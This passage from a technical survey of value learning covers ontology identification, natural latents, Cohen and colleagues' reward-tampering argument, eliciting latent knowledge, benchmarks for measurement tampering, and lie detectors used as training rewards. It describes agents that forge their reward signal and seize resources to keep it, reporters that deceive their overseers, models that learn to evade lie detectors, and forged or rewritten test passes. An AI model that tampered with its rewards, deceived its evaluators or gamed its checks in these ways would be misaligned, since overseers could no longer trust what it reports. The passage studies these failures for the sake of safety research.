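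For this combination to work, the agent should score each plan by what its present learning process would conclude from the data the plan would bring in. It then has a reason to ask, but it gains nothing by tampering with the process that interprets the answer. Programmers can easily make the mistake of scoring every simulated future by the agent's best present guess about the goal. This produces a TI-ignoring agent that sees no value in asking, like the sandwich drone scoring plans by its present probabilities.

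## Finding valued things in a learned world model

An agent can lose its goal even if it protects its utility function perfectly. A utility function over states of the world depends on the agent's ontology, the set of objects and variables its model uses to describe the world. When the agent learns a better model with a different ontology, the old function may not apply to anything in the new model.

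*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of an agent that programmers train to make diamonds. The programmers think of matter as atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They inspect the agent's early world model to see how it represents atoms, and write a tool that identifies them. The agent later discovers nuclear physics. The basic objects in its new model are protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms, so the tool finds no carbon and counts no diamonds in any outcome.

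This doesn't make the agent stop. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 0.999999. Its expected score for a plan is then

0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (diamonds the plan makes if carbon atoms are basic after all).

The first term is the same for every plan, so the agent's choice depends only on the second. The agent will act as if it lived in a world where basic carbon atoms are hidden somewhere, though it almost certainly doesn't.

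A chemist would recognise that the nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms. Soares uses the term "ontology identification" for the problem of getting an agent to do the same. The programmers can't write the translation in advance without knowing what physics the agent will discover. Soares suggests that the agent could keep its training examples and, whenever its model improves, work out again what their labels referred to. He finds this promising but thinks formalising it will take new ideas, including a better understanding of models with several levels, since people rarely think about things at the level of atoms.

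### Carrying a utility function to a new model

De Blanc had already proposed a method for small models in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He points out that an agent whose utility depends only on its sensor readings never has an ontological crisis, because the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. But that agent can forge its readings, so the second defence can't avoid the problem this way.

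In de Blanc's models, the world is in one of finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state s into a probability distribution over old states z. The new state's utility is then the average

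U₁(s) = Σ_z φ(z | s) × U₀(z).

To find φ, de Blanc also fits a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can imitate the other. For example, one can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying the action there, and translating the result back. The maps are chosen to minimise

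Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D is the KL divergence, added up over the columns of the two tables. It is zero if the tables are identical. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's description, because the formula printed in the paper multiplies tables whose sizes don't match.)

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The map below was the best result of ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the old cell 3.

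| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with de Blanc's goal goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as desired. The two models don't match exactly, though. When the agent steps right from new cell 3, it arrives in cell 4, but the translated prediction gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and cell 5 about 0.5.

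The last column shows where the answers become arbitrary. Old cell 3 was both next to the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, those descriptions fit two different cells. The method gives one of them full utility and the other about half, regardless of which one the designers meant.

A tie between maps can be worse than a compromise. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of the states. Suppose a sealed box holds either a diamond or a piece of glass, an action swaps them, and the agent's sensors show the same box either way. Let the new model be an exact copy of the old one. A map that takes diamond to diamond and glass to glass makes every term of the formula zero, but so does a map that swaps them. With the second map, an agent that valued diamonds will work to have glass in the box. A utility function over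 world states is supposed to capture differences like this one, which the sensors can't detect.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it is too slow for large models, and reports that the program found several local optima even in the corridor.

### Values about things nobody observes

De Blanc's agent translates its own goal, but an agent that serves people has to translate their goals from models that nobody wrote down. Wentworth describes this difficulty in a forum post, *The Pointers Problem*. He treats a person as an ideal reasoner whose model of the world consists mostly of latent variables, which the person infers but doesn't observe. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are latent variables in this sense, and they are what people care about.

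People also care about the true values of these variables, which they may never learn. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily. They may also want strangers on another continent to be happy, but if nothing they do affects those strangers, no record of their choices can show that preference.

An AI that asks people for their judgements learns about their estimates of the things they value, rather than the things themselves. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When pictures of mass graves appear, they mostly come from news reports, so the AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions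 instead, but people can't foresee everything an action will do, and some actions don't fit their concepts at all. Someone living before modern science, for example, had no concept of genetic engineering.

It would be better for the AI to optimise the variables themselves, if it could find them. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for the AI to help. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to each latent variable in a person's model.

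The AI's predictions may therefore be wrong if it plans with the person's model, but if it plans with its own, the things the person values may not appear in it. Assistance games avoid this dilemma by assuming that the human and the robot score the same state with the same reward function. Hibbard's agent, which searches its model for a match to a written description, does face it.

Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because some latent variables clearly correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, occur in many places, and examining one tells you about others. Even an alien with very different concepts could notice this pattern and use it to make predictions.

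### Variables that two models must share

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this remark about trees. According to *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on the same forum, the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself, and many kinds of mind will learn to use roughly the same summaries. If so, the designers could expect to find their own concepts in an AI's model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which a particular variable must be in the model.

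Alice and Bob each have a model that covers two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The models assign the same probability to everything that might happen there, but may use different latent variables to explain it, L in Alice's model and M in Bob's. Each latent variable satisfies a condition called mediation, which means that once you know its value, learning X₁ gives you no more information about X₂.

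Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is close to a natural latent. You can work it out from either of two well-separated regions of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed motions in one region give you almost no information about those in the other.

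If L is a natural latent, Bob's variable M determines it, whatever M is. The proof is short in the exact case. By redundancy there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal L, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. L is therefore constant given M, which means that M determines L.

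Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

One of de Blanc's examples shows how this could help an agent. The agent's goal is to keep a region of gas at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic. If both models make the same predictions about two parts of the gas, and the new model explains what those parts have in common, then the new model's variables must determine the temperature. The theorem doesn't show where the new model represents temperature, however. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer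 to which natural latents.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and each time notes whether heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the average uncertainty about it is only 0.058 bits once the second batch is known. The theorem's error bound is twice this, so the bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

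### A weaker kind of natural latent

Redundancy in the sense above is a strong requirement. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of a room's temperature, which affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Even if either sign tells you as much about the temperature as both together, you still don't know the temperature, so it isn't redundant. Wentworth and Lorell call the temperature in this case a stochastic natural latent. It would be a deterministic natural latent if each sign alone determined it.

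Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because one can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, but the translation guarantee needs a deterministic latent. In the example, either sign nearly determines a coarser variable: whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an approximate deterministic latent exists whenever an approximate stochastic one does. They announced a proof in August 2025, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it.

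In August 2026, Lorell produced a new proof with the help of language models and checked it in the proof language Lean. It shows that the total error of the deterministic latent is at most a constant times that of the stochastic one. The constant was at first 1,771, and later proofs reduced it to 96. Even with 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that a deterministic one exists with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is almost as much uncertainty as a coin toss. Numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is around 2, which would make the theorem far more useful.

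### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn new words from a few examples, so they must already have most of the concept before they hear the word. They also cite signs that neural networks contain human concepts and that different networks converge on similar representations, but they report no experiments of their own. They expect this convergence because a natural latent, where one exists, is the smallest variable that still links the things a system has to predict, and a system that can pass on only a little information will tend to keep that variable.

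Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether the variables inside a trained network are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 post, criticises the theory of natural latents for having too few worked examples and for not rigorously connecting its mathematics to real concepts.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a method that trains a network to represent related views of the same thing similarly, while keeping the overall distribution of its representations bell-shaped. They prove that, in a broad class of worlds whose true latent variables change by fixed rules plus random noise, the method recovers those variables up to a linear transformation. This result is stronger than a guarantee that the representations contain the information in some form. But a linear transformation can mix the variables together, so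 someone still has to find the combination that represents diamonds.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) searched for high-level variables in a small network trained on a divisibility task, without specifying them in advance. The variables it found had an average correlation of 0.80 with one known concept. Agreement with two others was 0.55 and 0.32, compared with at most 0.14 for control concepts. The low figures are hard to interpret because the network may have solved the problem differently, for instance with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

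Finding a variable is also not enough to control it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), individual features inside language models typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing one feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings.

### Missing variables and near agreement

Some pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose two witnesses each say "yes" or "no" equally often and agree nine times out of ten. Since every combination of answers sometimes occurs, only a constant can be determined with certainty from either answer alone, and a constant can't explain why the witnesses usually agree. Allowing an approximate latent doesn't help much. A constant leaves 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained, and using one witness's answer as the latent leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that answer for anyone who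 hears only the other witness.

Many of the things in Wentworth's examples look like poor candidates for natural latents. A missing friend's happiness may leave no observable trace, let alone two that each determine whether the friend is happy. The best reply is that the general concept of happiness could still be a natural latent across many people, even if one person's happiness isn't. Demski's *Condensation* introduces a related theory of the same name by Sam Eisenstat. The theory is more flexible because it allows different latent variables for different groups of observations, but in the ideal case it too requires each observation in a group to determine the variables that the group shares.

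The theorem also assumes that the two agents make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell show that near agreement isn't enough. Suppose a channel carries a message of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel working perfectly. The other agent reverses these probabilities. For the first agent, an empty variable is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For the second, the whole message is a natural latent, with a similar error. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

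Readers of the post doubted that this matters much in practice. The two agents hold opposite views about the channel, and a single experiment can rightly change how a scientist divides up a system. Wentworth and Lorell also constructed the latents another way, which brings the two agents within about 100 bits of each other on what each value implies about the message. They proved a general bound for this construction, but it loosens as the number of variables grows.

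An AI is useful partly because it predicts better than people do, so its predictions will rarely match theirs exactly. But the theorem requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂, and the designers can look for parts of the world that the AI and people both already predict well.

### Optimising an approximate match

A good match on past data may still fail once an agent optimises it. Demski, in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*, argues from Goodhart's law that "an approximate value function is almost never good enough". Carol's coin shows how a small average error can be misleading, because nearly all of the 0.058 bits come from the roughly 6 per cent of cases in which the bias is close to 1/2. In those cases, one batch gives almost no information about the majority in the other. If an agent's plans tend to bring about such cases, a small average error on past data does not make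 the match reliable.

Soares describes how this could happen with a more important goal. Suppose the agent identifies "happy people" with human-shaped objects that show signs of positive emotion. Almost every such object so far has been about two metres tall and has mattered morally. But the goal doesn't include size or moral worth, and the agent can make far more of these objects if they are tiny machines without minds. The natural-latents theorem doesn't rule out this failure, because it concerns a fixed distribution over X₁ and X₂, and the agent's actions change that distribution.

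Soares thinks patching such a goal one loophole at a time is neither feasible nor safe, since the agent will move to the nearest remaining loophole. He mentions systems that optimise less strongly as a promising alternative. The quantilising agent is one example.

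## Telling the goal apart from its measurement

An agent whose model of the world contains diamonds may still be wrong about whether diamonds are its goal. If it learns the goal from rewards, it has to work out whether the rewards are for diamonds or for the signals that indicate diamonds. Both explanations fit the evidence as long as the signals are accurate.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no evidence can show the agent that its goal is the diamonds rather than the message about them. The agent can never distinguish the message from the thing in the world that it describes.

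### The box and the camera

One example is a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The designers want an agent to make this number as high as possible. They point a camera at the screen, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

The agent has to learn a model that predicts its rewards. The reward is the number on the box in the distal model, μ_dist, and the number the camera records in the proximal model, μ_prox. The two models make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera.

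The agent can test the two models by holding up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. If the box shows 0.7, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.7 and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, because the program reads whatever number is in the picture. This refutes the distal model, which is the one the designers hoped the agent would learn.

The designers could watch for the paper and send a reward of 0 whenever they see it. This would refute the proximal model as stated, but not a version in which the reward is whatever number finally reaches the agent. Nothing can refute that version, because every reward the agent receives is such a number.

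Everitt and Hutter, who met the same hypothesis in the value learner's pool, suggested that it might have too little prior weight to matter. A simple calculation shows that even a small weight can be enough. Suppose that honest work keeps the box at 0.7, that the test costs the agent 0.1 in effort, and that N steps remain afterwards. If q is the probability of the proximal model, the agent's expected gain from testing is

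q × (1 − 0.7) × N − 0.1.

With q = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the gain is 2.9, so an agent that is 99 per cent sure that the box is what counts will still try the paper.

Once the test has worked, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. People might take the paper away, so the agent also gains by stopping them. Some risk to the signal always remains, and the agent can use more energy and materials to reduce it. According to the University of Oxford, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

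### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal model.
4. A test that separates the two models is cheap according to both of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
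6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the test, and the last two lead from a successful test to lasting control of the reward by an agent more powerful than people.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on the agent's surroundings. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than one containing the Earth, a computer simulating chess and a memory cell recording the result. Such an agent might reasonably dismiss the proximal model. An agent that does useful work in the physical world has to model that world anyway, so including the camera adds little complexity.

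Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might avoid the problem. A myopic agent maximises reward over only the next few steps. With N = 10 in the calculation above, the test loses 0.07 on average, so the agent doesn't run it. An imitation learner copies what people do and has no reward to secure. A quantilising agent chooses at random among good actions, so it won't necessarily run a test that raises its expected reward. A risk-averse agent judges each plan by the most pessimistic model it still considers plausible. Under the distal model, the sheet of paper gains nothing and takes effort, while honest work is worth 0.7 per step under either model, so this agent keeps working.

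All of these involve trade-offs. Many developers will want agents that plan over months, which a myopic agent can't do. A quantilising agent that draws its actions from an imitation of people may not be much more capable than they are. It can also exploit gaps in the imitation. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator that accounts for its uncertainty about what a person would do gives some probability to many actions, a few of which may be dangerous.

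Inverse reinforcement learning protects against reward corruption less than one might expect. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the designers specify in advance how the human's actions relate to the hidden goal θ. A robot that has to learn this relation itself receives only recordings of the human's actions, so it can hypothesize that its goal concerns the recordings.

### Replies to the argument

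Critics object that a trained agent need not pursue reward at all. A monk may understand that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because they foresee that it would change what they care about. Similarly, an agent could understand the proximal model and have no interest in acting on it. Cohen discusses this objection in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

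Elsewhere, Cohen answers by imagining an agent that plays a series of new video games, with fifty tries at each. It can do well only by forming ideas about where reward comes from, testing them and acting on the results. Cohen thinks it doesn't matter whether the agent wants reward for its own sake, because an agent that deliberately seeks reward for any reason will behave the same way.

I think this answer works for the games but not for everything else the agent does. An agent could pursue points because it likes winning, and not want to hold up a sheet of paper when the game is over. The argument is about agents that choose actions by predicted reward, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

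Another objection is that the test itself may be harmless. One reader accepted that advanced agents may interfere with their rewards but couldn't see how a catastrophe follows without further premises. The fifth and sixth assumptions are meant to supply that link, but they are the hardest to check because they concern contests between people and agents that don't yet exist.

Belief-based rewards avoid learning the goal from messages, but somebody then has to read the agent's beliefs correctly.

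### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts from what the agent knows. A camera may be unable to distinguish a diamond from a good fake, but a system that planned to swap them presumably represents the swap somewhere internally. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such facts.

One example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond. A trained predictor uses a camera's images and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video gets the highest score from the second model.

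Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might replace the diamond with a copy or put a screen in front of the camera, and the video would look perfect. More cameras would make this harder, but the system would still search for plans that fake the footage from all of them.

To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to take the screen into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The designers can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and they hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

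Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every position in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video.

| | Diamond safe | Diamond gone, and the video shows it | Diamond gone, but the video shows a diamond |
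|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | "Yes" | "No" | "No" |
| Human simulator | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters differ only in the last column. When the deception is good enough, people can't label those cases correctly, so the training data can't include them. Any labelling mistakes in the training data make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and gets the better score.

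As in the box-and-camera example, two rules fit the data equally well, but here human judgement takes the place of the camera. The problem arises if training selects the wrong rule, even if the reporter runs no test and has no goals.

### Better data and its limits

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method fails. The aim is a method that works in the worst case, so the situation doesn't have to be likely.

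The builder first suggests that a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label the results, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would give wrong answers in training. But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful observer who checks all hundred flaws. It would pass training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

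The builder next proposes having AI assistants teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases. The breaker replies that training a network directly may be a more efficient way to gain knowledge than doing science that people can follow. The predictor would then still have more knowledge than the people labelling the cases, for any given amount of computing.

Finally, the builder lets people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if they would never have found it themselves. That model may not include diamonds or robbers, in which case people can't use it to answer the question. This is the ontology identification problem that Soares described for diamonds and carbon atoms.

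In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most proposals were attempts to find a property that the direct translator has and the human simulator lacks.

One such property is continuity. Imagine a series of thefts in which the robber raises the screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until the tenth screen goes up between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so the direct translator gives the same answer for both. The human simulator's answer is "gone" for the first nine thefts and "safe" for the tenth. Designers could penalise such jumps, but this fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then change the internal state only slightly but the facts it represents a lot, so the direct translator's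 answers would jump too.

Another group of proposals rewarded the reporter if its answers helped a second AI, for example one that had to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help with this, but answers written in code might too. When people can't tell what the right answer is, a dishonest reporter can choose its answers to carry hidden information to the second AI.

### What feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee

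Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, used causal influence diagrams to formalise part of this discussion and prove theorems about it. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer. In suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding correct answers can therefore encourage honesty where the designers can check those answers.

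Training data can fail to distinguish a goal from its measurement, even when every label is right. Suppose an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. An agent trained on these labels may learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. The two predictions differ only for code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

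Friedl and colleagues prove two results about an evaluator who rewards the answers they believe to be true:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator instead of being honest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator.

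If the evaluator is predictably wrong about 10 cases in 1,000, an agent that knows the truth and reports it earns 990 points, while an agent that imitates the evaluator earns 1,000. If the evaluator is right about all 1,000 cases, both earn 1,000 points, so feedback on behaviour does not favour either agent during training.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The second result shows that training doesn't guarantee honesty, but not how often training will go wrong. It also covers only training strategies that are indifferent between agents that do equally well, so a method that examines an agent's internal workings, or a learning algorithm that happens to favour honest agents, could still succeed. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which removes the ontology problem and makes the task easier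 than it would be in practice.

### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

Experiments need cases where the researchers know the truth but the system under test isn't given it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four sets of such cases. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. When all the measurements are "yes", the example is a real positive if the true answer is also "yes" and a fake positive if it is "no".

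The examples come in two groups. The trusted group contains only simple cases, and its measurements always match the truth. The untrusted group is more varied and includes fake positives, which aren't labelled as fake in the detector's training data. This imitates a developer who understands a system's early behaviour and later loses track of what it is doing.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
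|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a short program has run? | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | The program removes the diamond, leaves a hard rock and rewrites the other two readings |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | Three checks by an auditor | The AI forges the bank's website and the transaction records |
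| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features that an edited version should then have | Other conditions cause edits with similar features |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Test cases | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

The score, known as the AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

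Each dataset had its own language model, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. As simple baselines, Roger and colleagues trained the model to predict the measurements, either on the trusted examples alone or on all of them. They then tried four less obvious methods. Three of these trained a probe on the internal activity of a model that had learned to predict the measurements:

- Probing for evidence of tampering uses untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree. Some of these may be failed attempts at tampering, so a probe that recognises them may also recognise successful attempts.
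- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the model's activity that best reflects the measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted examples. With the measurements hidden, the probe may pick up the truth instead.

The fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, leaves out some untrusted examples when training the model's overall prediction, so that the model is less likely to learn to associate signs of tampering with a positive result.

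All four methods clearly beat the baselines on the diamond dataset, though the paper's summaries are inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling, a probe trained on the true answers. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect. Some probes trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the fakes higher than the real cases. Probing for evidence also beat the baselines on text properties, but again didn't approach the ceiling. On function correctness, the dataset closest to everyday programming, no method beat the baselines.

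This pattern may arise because the vault and the stories contain failed attempts at tampering that leave strong evidence, while the other two datasets don't. If real systems leave such traces, detecting tampering could be easier than eliciting knowledge in general, but a system that tampers perfectly or not at all would leave none. The function dataset was also hard because the model predicted the measurements poorly.

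Roger and colleagues used fixed examples, so nothing in their datasets was trying to evade the detectors.

### Comparing what models say with what they do

Today's language models can answer questions about their beliefs directly, and researchers have begun to check the answers against the models' choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about each case from a large number of its responses, then measured how much of that belief a single stated probability captures. For the best models, one stated probability achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the inferred belief. Weaker models' statements were a significantly worse guide, and their actions fitted their beliefs less well.

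This is encouraging for designers who want to just ask the model. But it shows that a model's words and actions agree, not that either reflects all the information the model has. A model could also do well on this measure if it based both its answers and its actions on what a person would believe.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for hidden knowledge. Suppose a model gives every patient a 50 per cent chance of being ill, but recommends treatment mostly for those who turn out to be ill. Its recommendations then predict illness better than its stated probabilities do. If the model is choosing rationally, it must be using information that those probabilities leave out. The researchers train one predictor on the stated beliefs alone and another on both the stated beliefs and the model's actions, then check whether the second predicts the truth better.

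This would expose a human simulator attached to a well-informed planner as long as somebody eventually finds out the truth, but in the important SmartVault cases nobody does.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to draw out the hidden knowledge through training. It treats the gap between what models know and what they say as established, citing evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right. The model trains on evaluations of varying quality, each labelled with how good it is. Users then ask it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. But the training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate from real ones, and two rules that agree about every real evaluator may differ about the ideal one.

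### When the detector becomes the reward

A detector that does well on fixed examples may fail once a model earns reward by passing it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested this by training language models with lie detectors of different quality. Reinforcement learning produced an honest model when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, but a deceptive one when it caught 57 per cent, and nearly all of the deceptive model's answers passed the detector.

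The honest model's detector scores were distributed much like those of truthful answers in the dataset. The deceptive model's answers stayed below the threshold for a lie, but many scored much closer to it than truthful answers do. Developers who looked only at the share of answers that passed would have missed this warning. Raised scores don't reliably indicate deception, however, because an honest model trained directly on preferences, with a detector that caught about 80 per cent of lies, also had them.

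How many lies or fakes a detector has to catch depends on how hard the honest task is. Suppose that tampering always makes the measurements look good and that the detector catches a fraction t of it. Honest work succeeds with probability p, and the detector wrongly rejects a fraction f of the successes. If every accepted result earns 1, tampering pays better when

1 − t > p × (1 − f).

If honest work succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the detector wrongly rejects a tenth of the successes, honest work earns an average reward of 0.045. If the detector catches 90 per cent of tampering, tampering earns 0.1. The detector would have to catch at least 95.5 per cent of tampering for honest work to earn as much. Penalising the agent for each detected attempt lowers the required detection rate, but it doesn't reduce the reward for undetected tampering. Uesato and colleagues' agent in REALab learned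 to evade such a penalty.

The calculation also treats all tampering as equally easy to catch. An AUROC of 0.9 could mean that the detector ranks nine tenths of the fakes below every real positive and the other tenth above them all. Training would then reward a model for finding that last tenth. Developers therefore need to know how well a detector does on the kind of tampering it catches least often before they use its output as a reward.

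Developers can learn this only by training models against the detector and comparing the results with correct answers withheld from both. If the detector reads the internal activity of the model being trained, they must also check that training doesn't change how that model represents tampering. Prasad and colleagues avoided this problem by having the detector read a frozen copy of the model. But developers can make the comparison only where they have a way to find out the truth, so they still have to assume that the detector will work in the cases where they need it most.

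## Rewards taken from tests and real outcomes

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing tasks where a program can check whether the result is right, for example by running code against tests, comparing an answer with a known solution, or checking every step of a proof. Simulators and measurements of real outcomes can also supply rewards. With all of these sources, it is harder to earn a high reward with an answer that merely looks good, but an agent may still find another way to raise the reward.

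### How a checker produces a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checking program takes the place of the reward model. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) formulates it, training maximises the average of

verify(y, y*) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model),

where y is the model's answer and y* is the reference for checking it. The penalty works as it does in RLHF, and only the source of the score has changed.

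The score can have several parts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that gave one reward for the right format and another for the right answer. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave each program a model wrote a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test.

Wu and Tang trained their models with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. It gives each answer an advantage:

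advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes four programs. One passes every test and earns 3.5, two compile but fail a test and earn 0.5 each, and one doesn't compile and earns 0. The average reward is 1.125 and the standard deviation is about 1.39, so the advantages are 1.71, −0.45, −0.45 and −0.81. Training makes the first program more likely and the others less likely.

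This calculation uses nothing but the rewards. If the model got its 3.5 by rewriting the tests, training would reinforce that just as strongly. The effect is also greater when success is rare, as on the hard problems where Lyu and colleagues' models exploited their judges. If every program in a group compiles and a fraction p of them pass, each passing program has an advantage of

√((1 − p)/p).

In a group of eight, a forged pass has an advantage of 0.77 if four honest programs also pass, but 2.65 if none do.

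### What a checker can miss

A fixed program always gives the same answer the same score, uses almost no compute, and lets developers work out exactly what it rewards. For these reasons, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends checkable tasks wherever possible. An elegant but wrong solution earns nothing, and there is no reward model whose errors the model could exploit.

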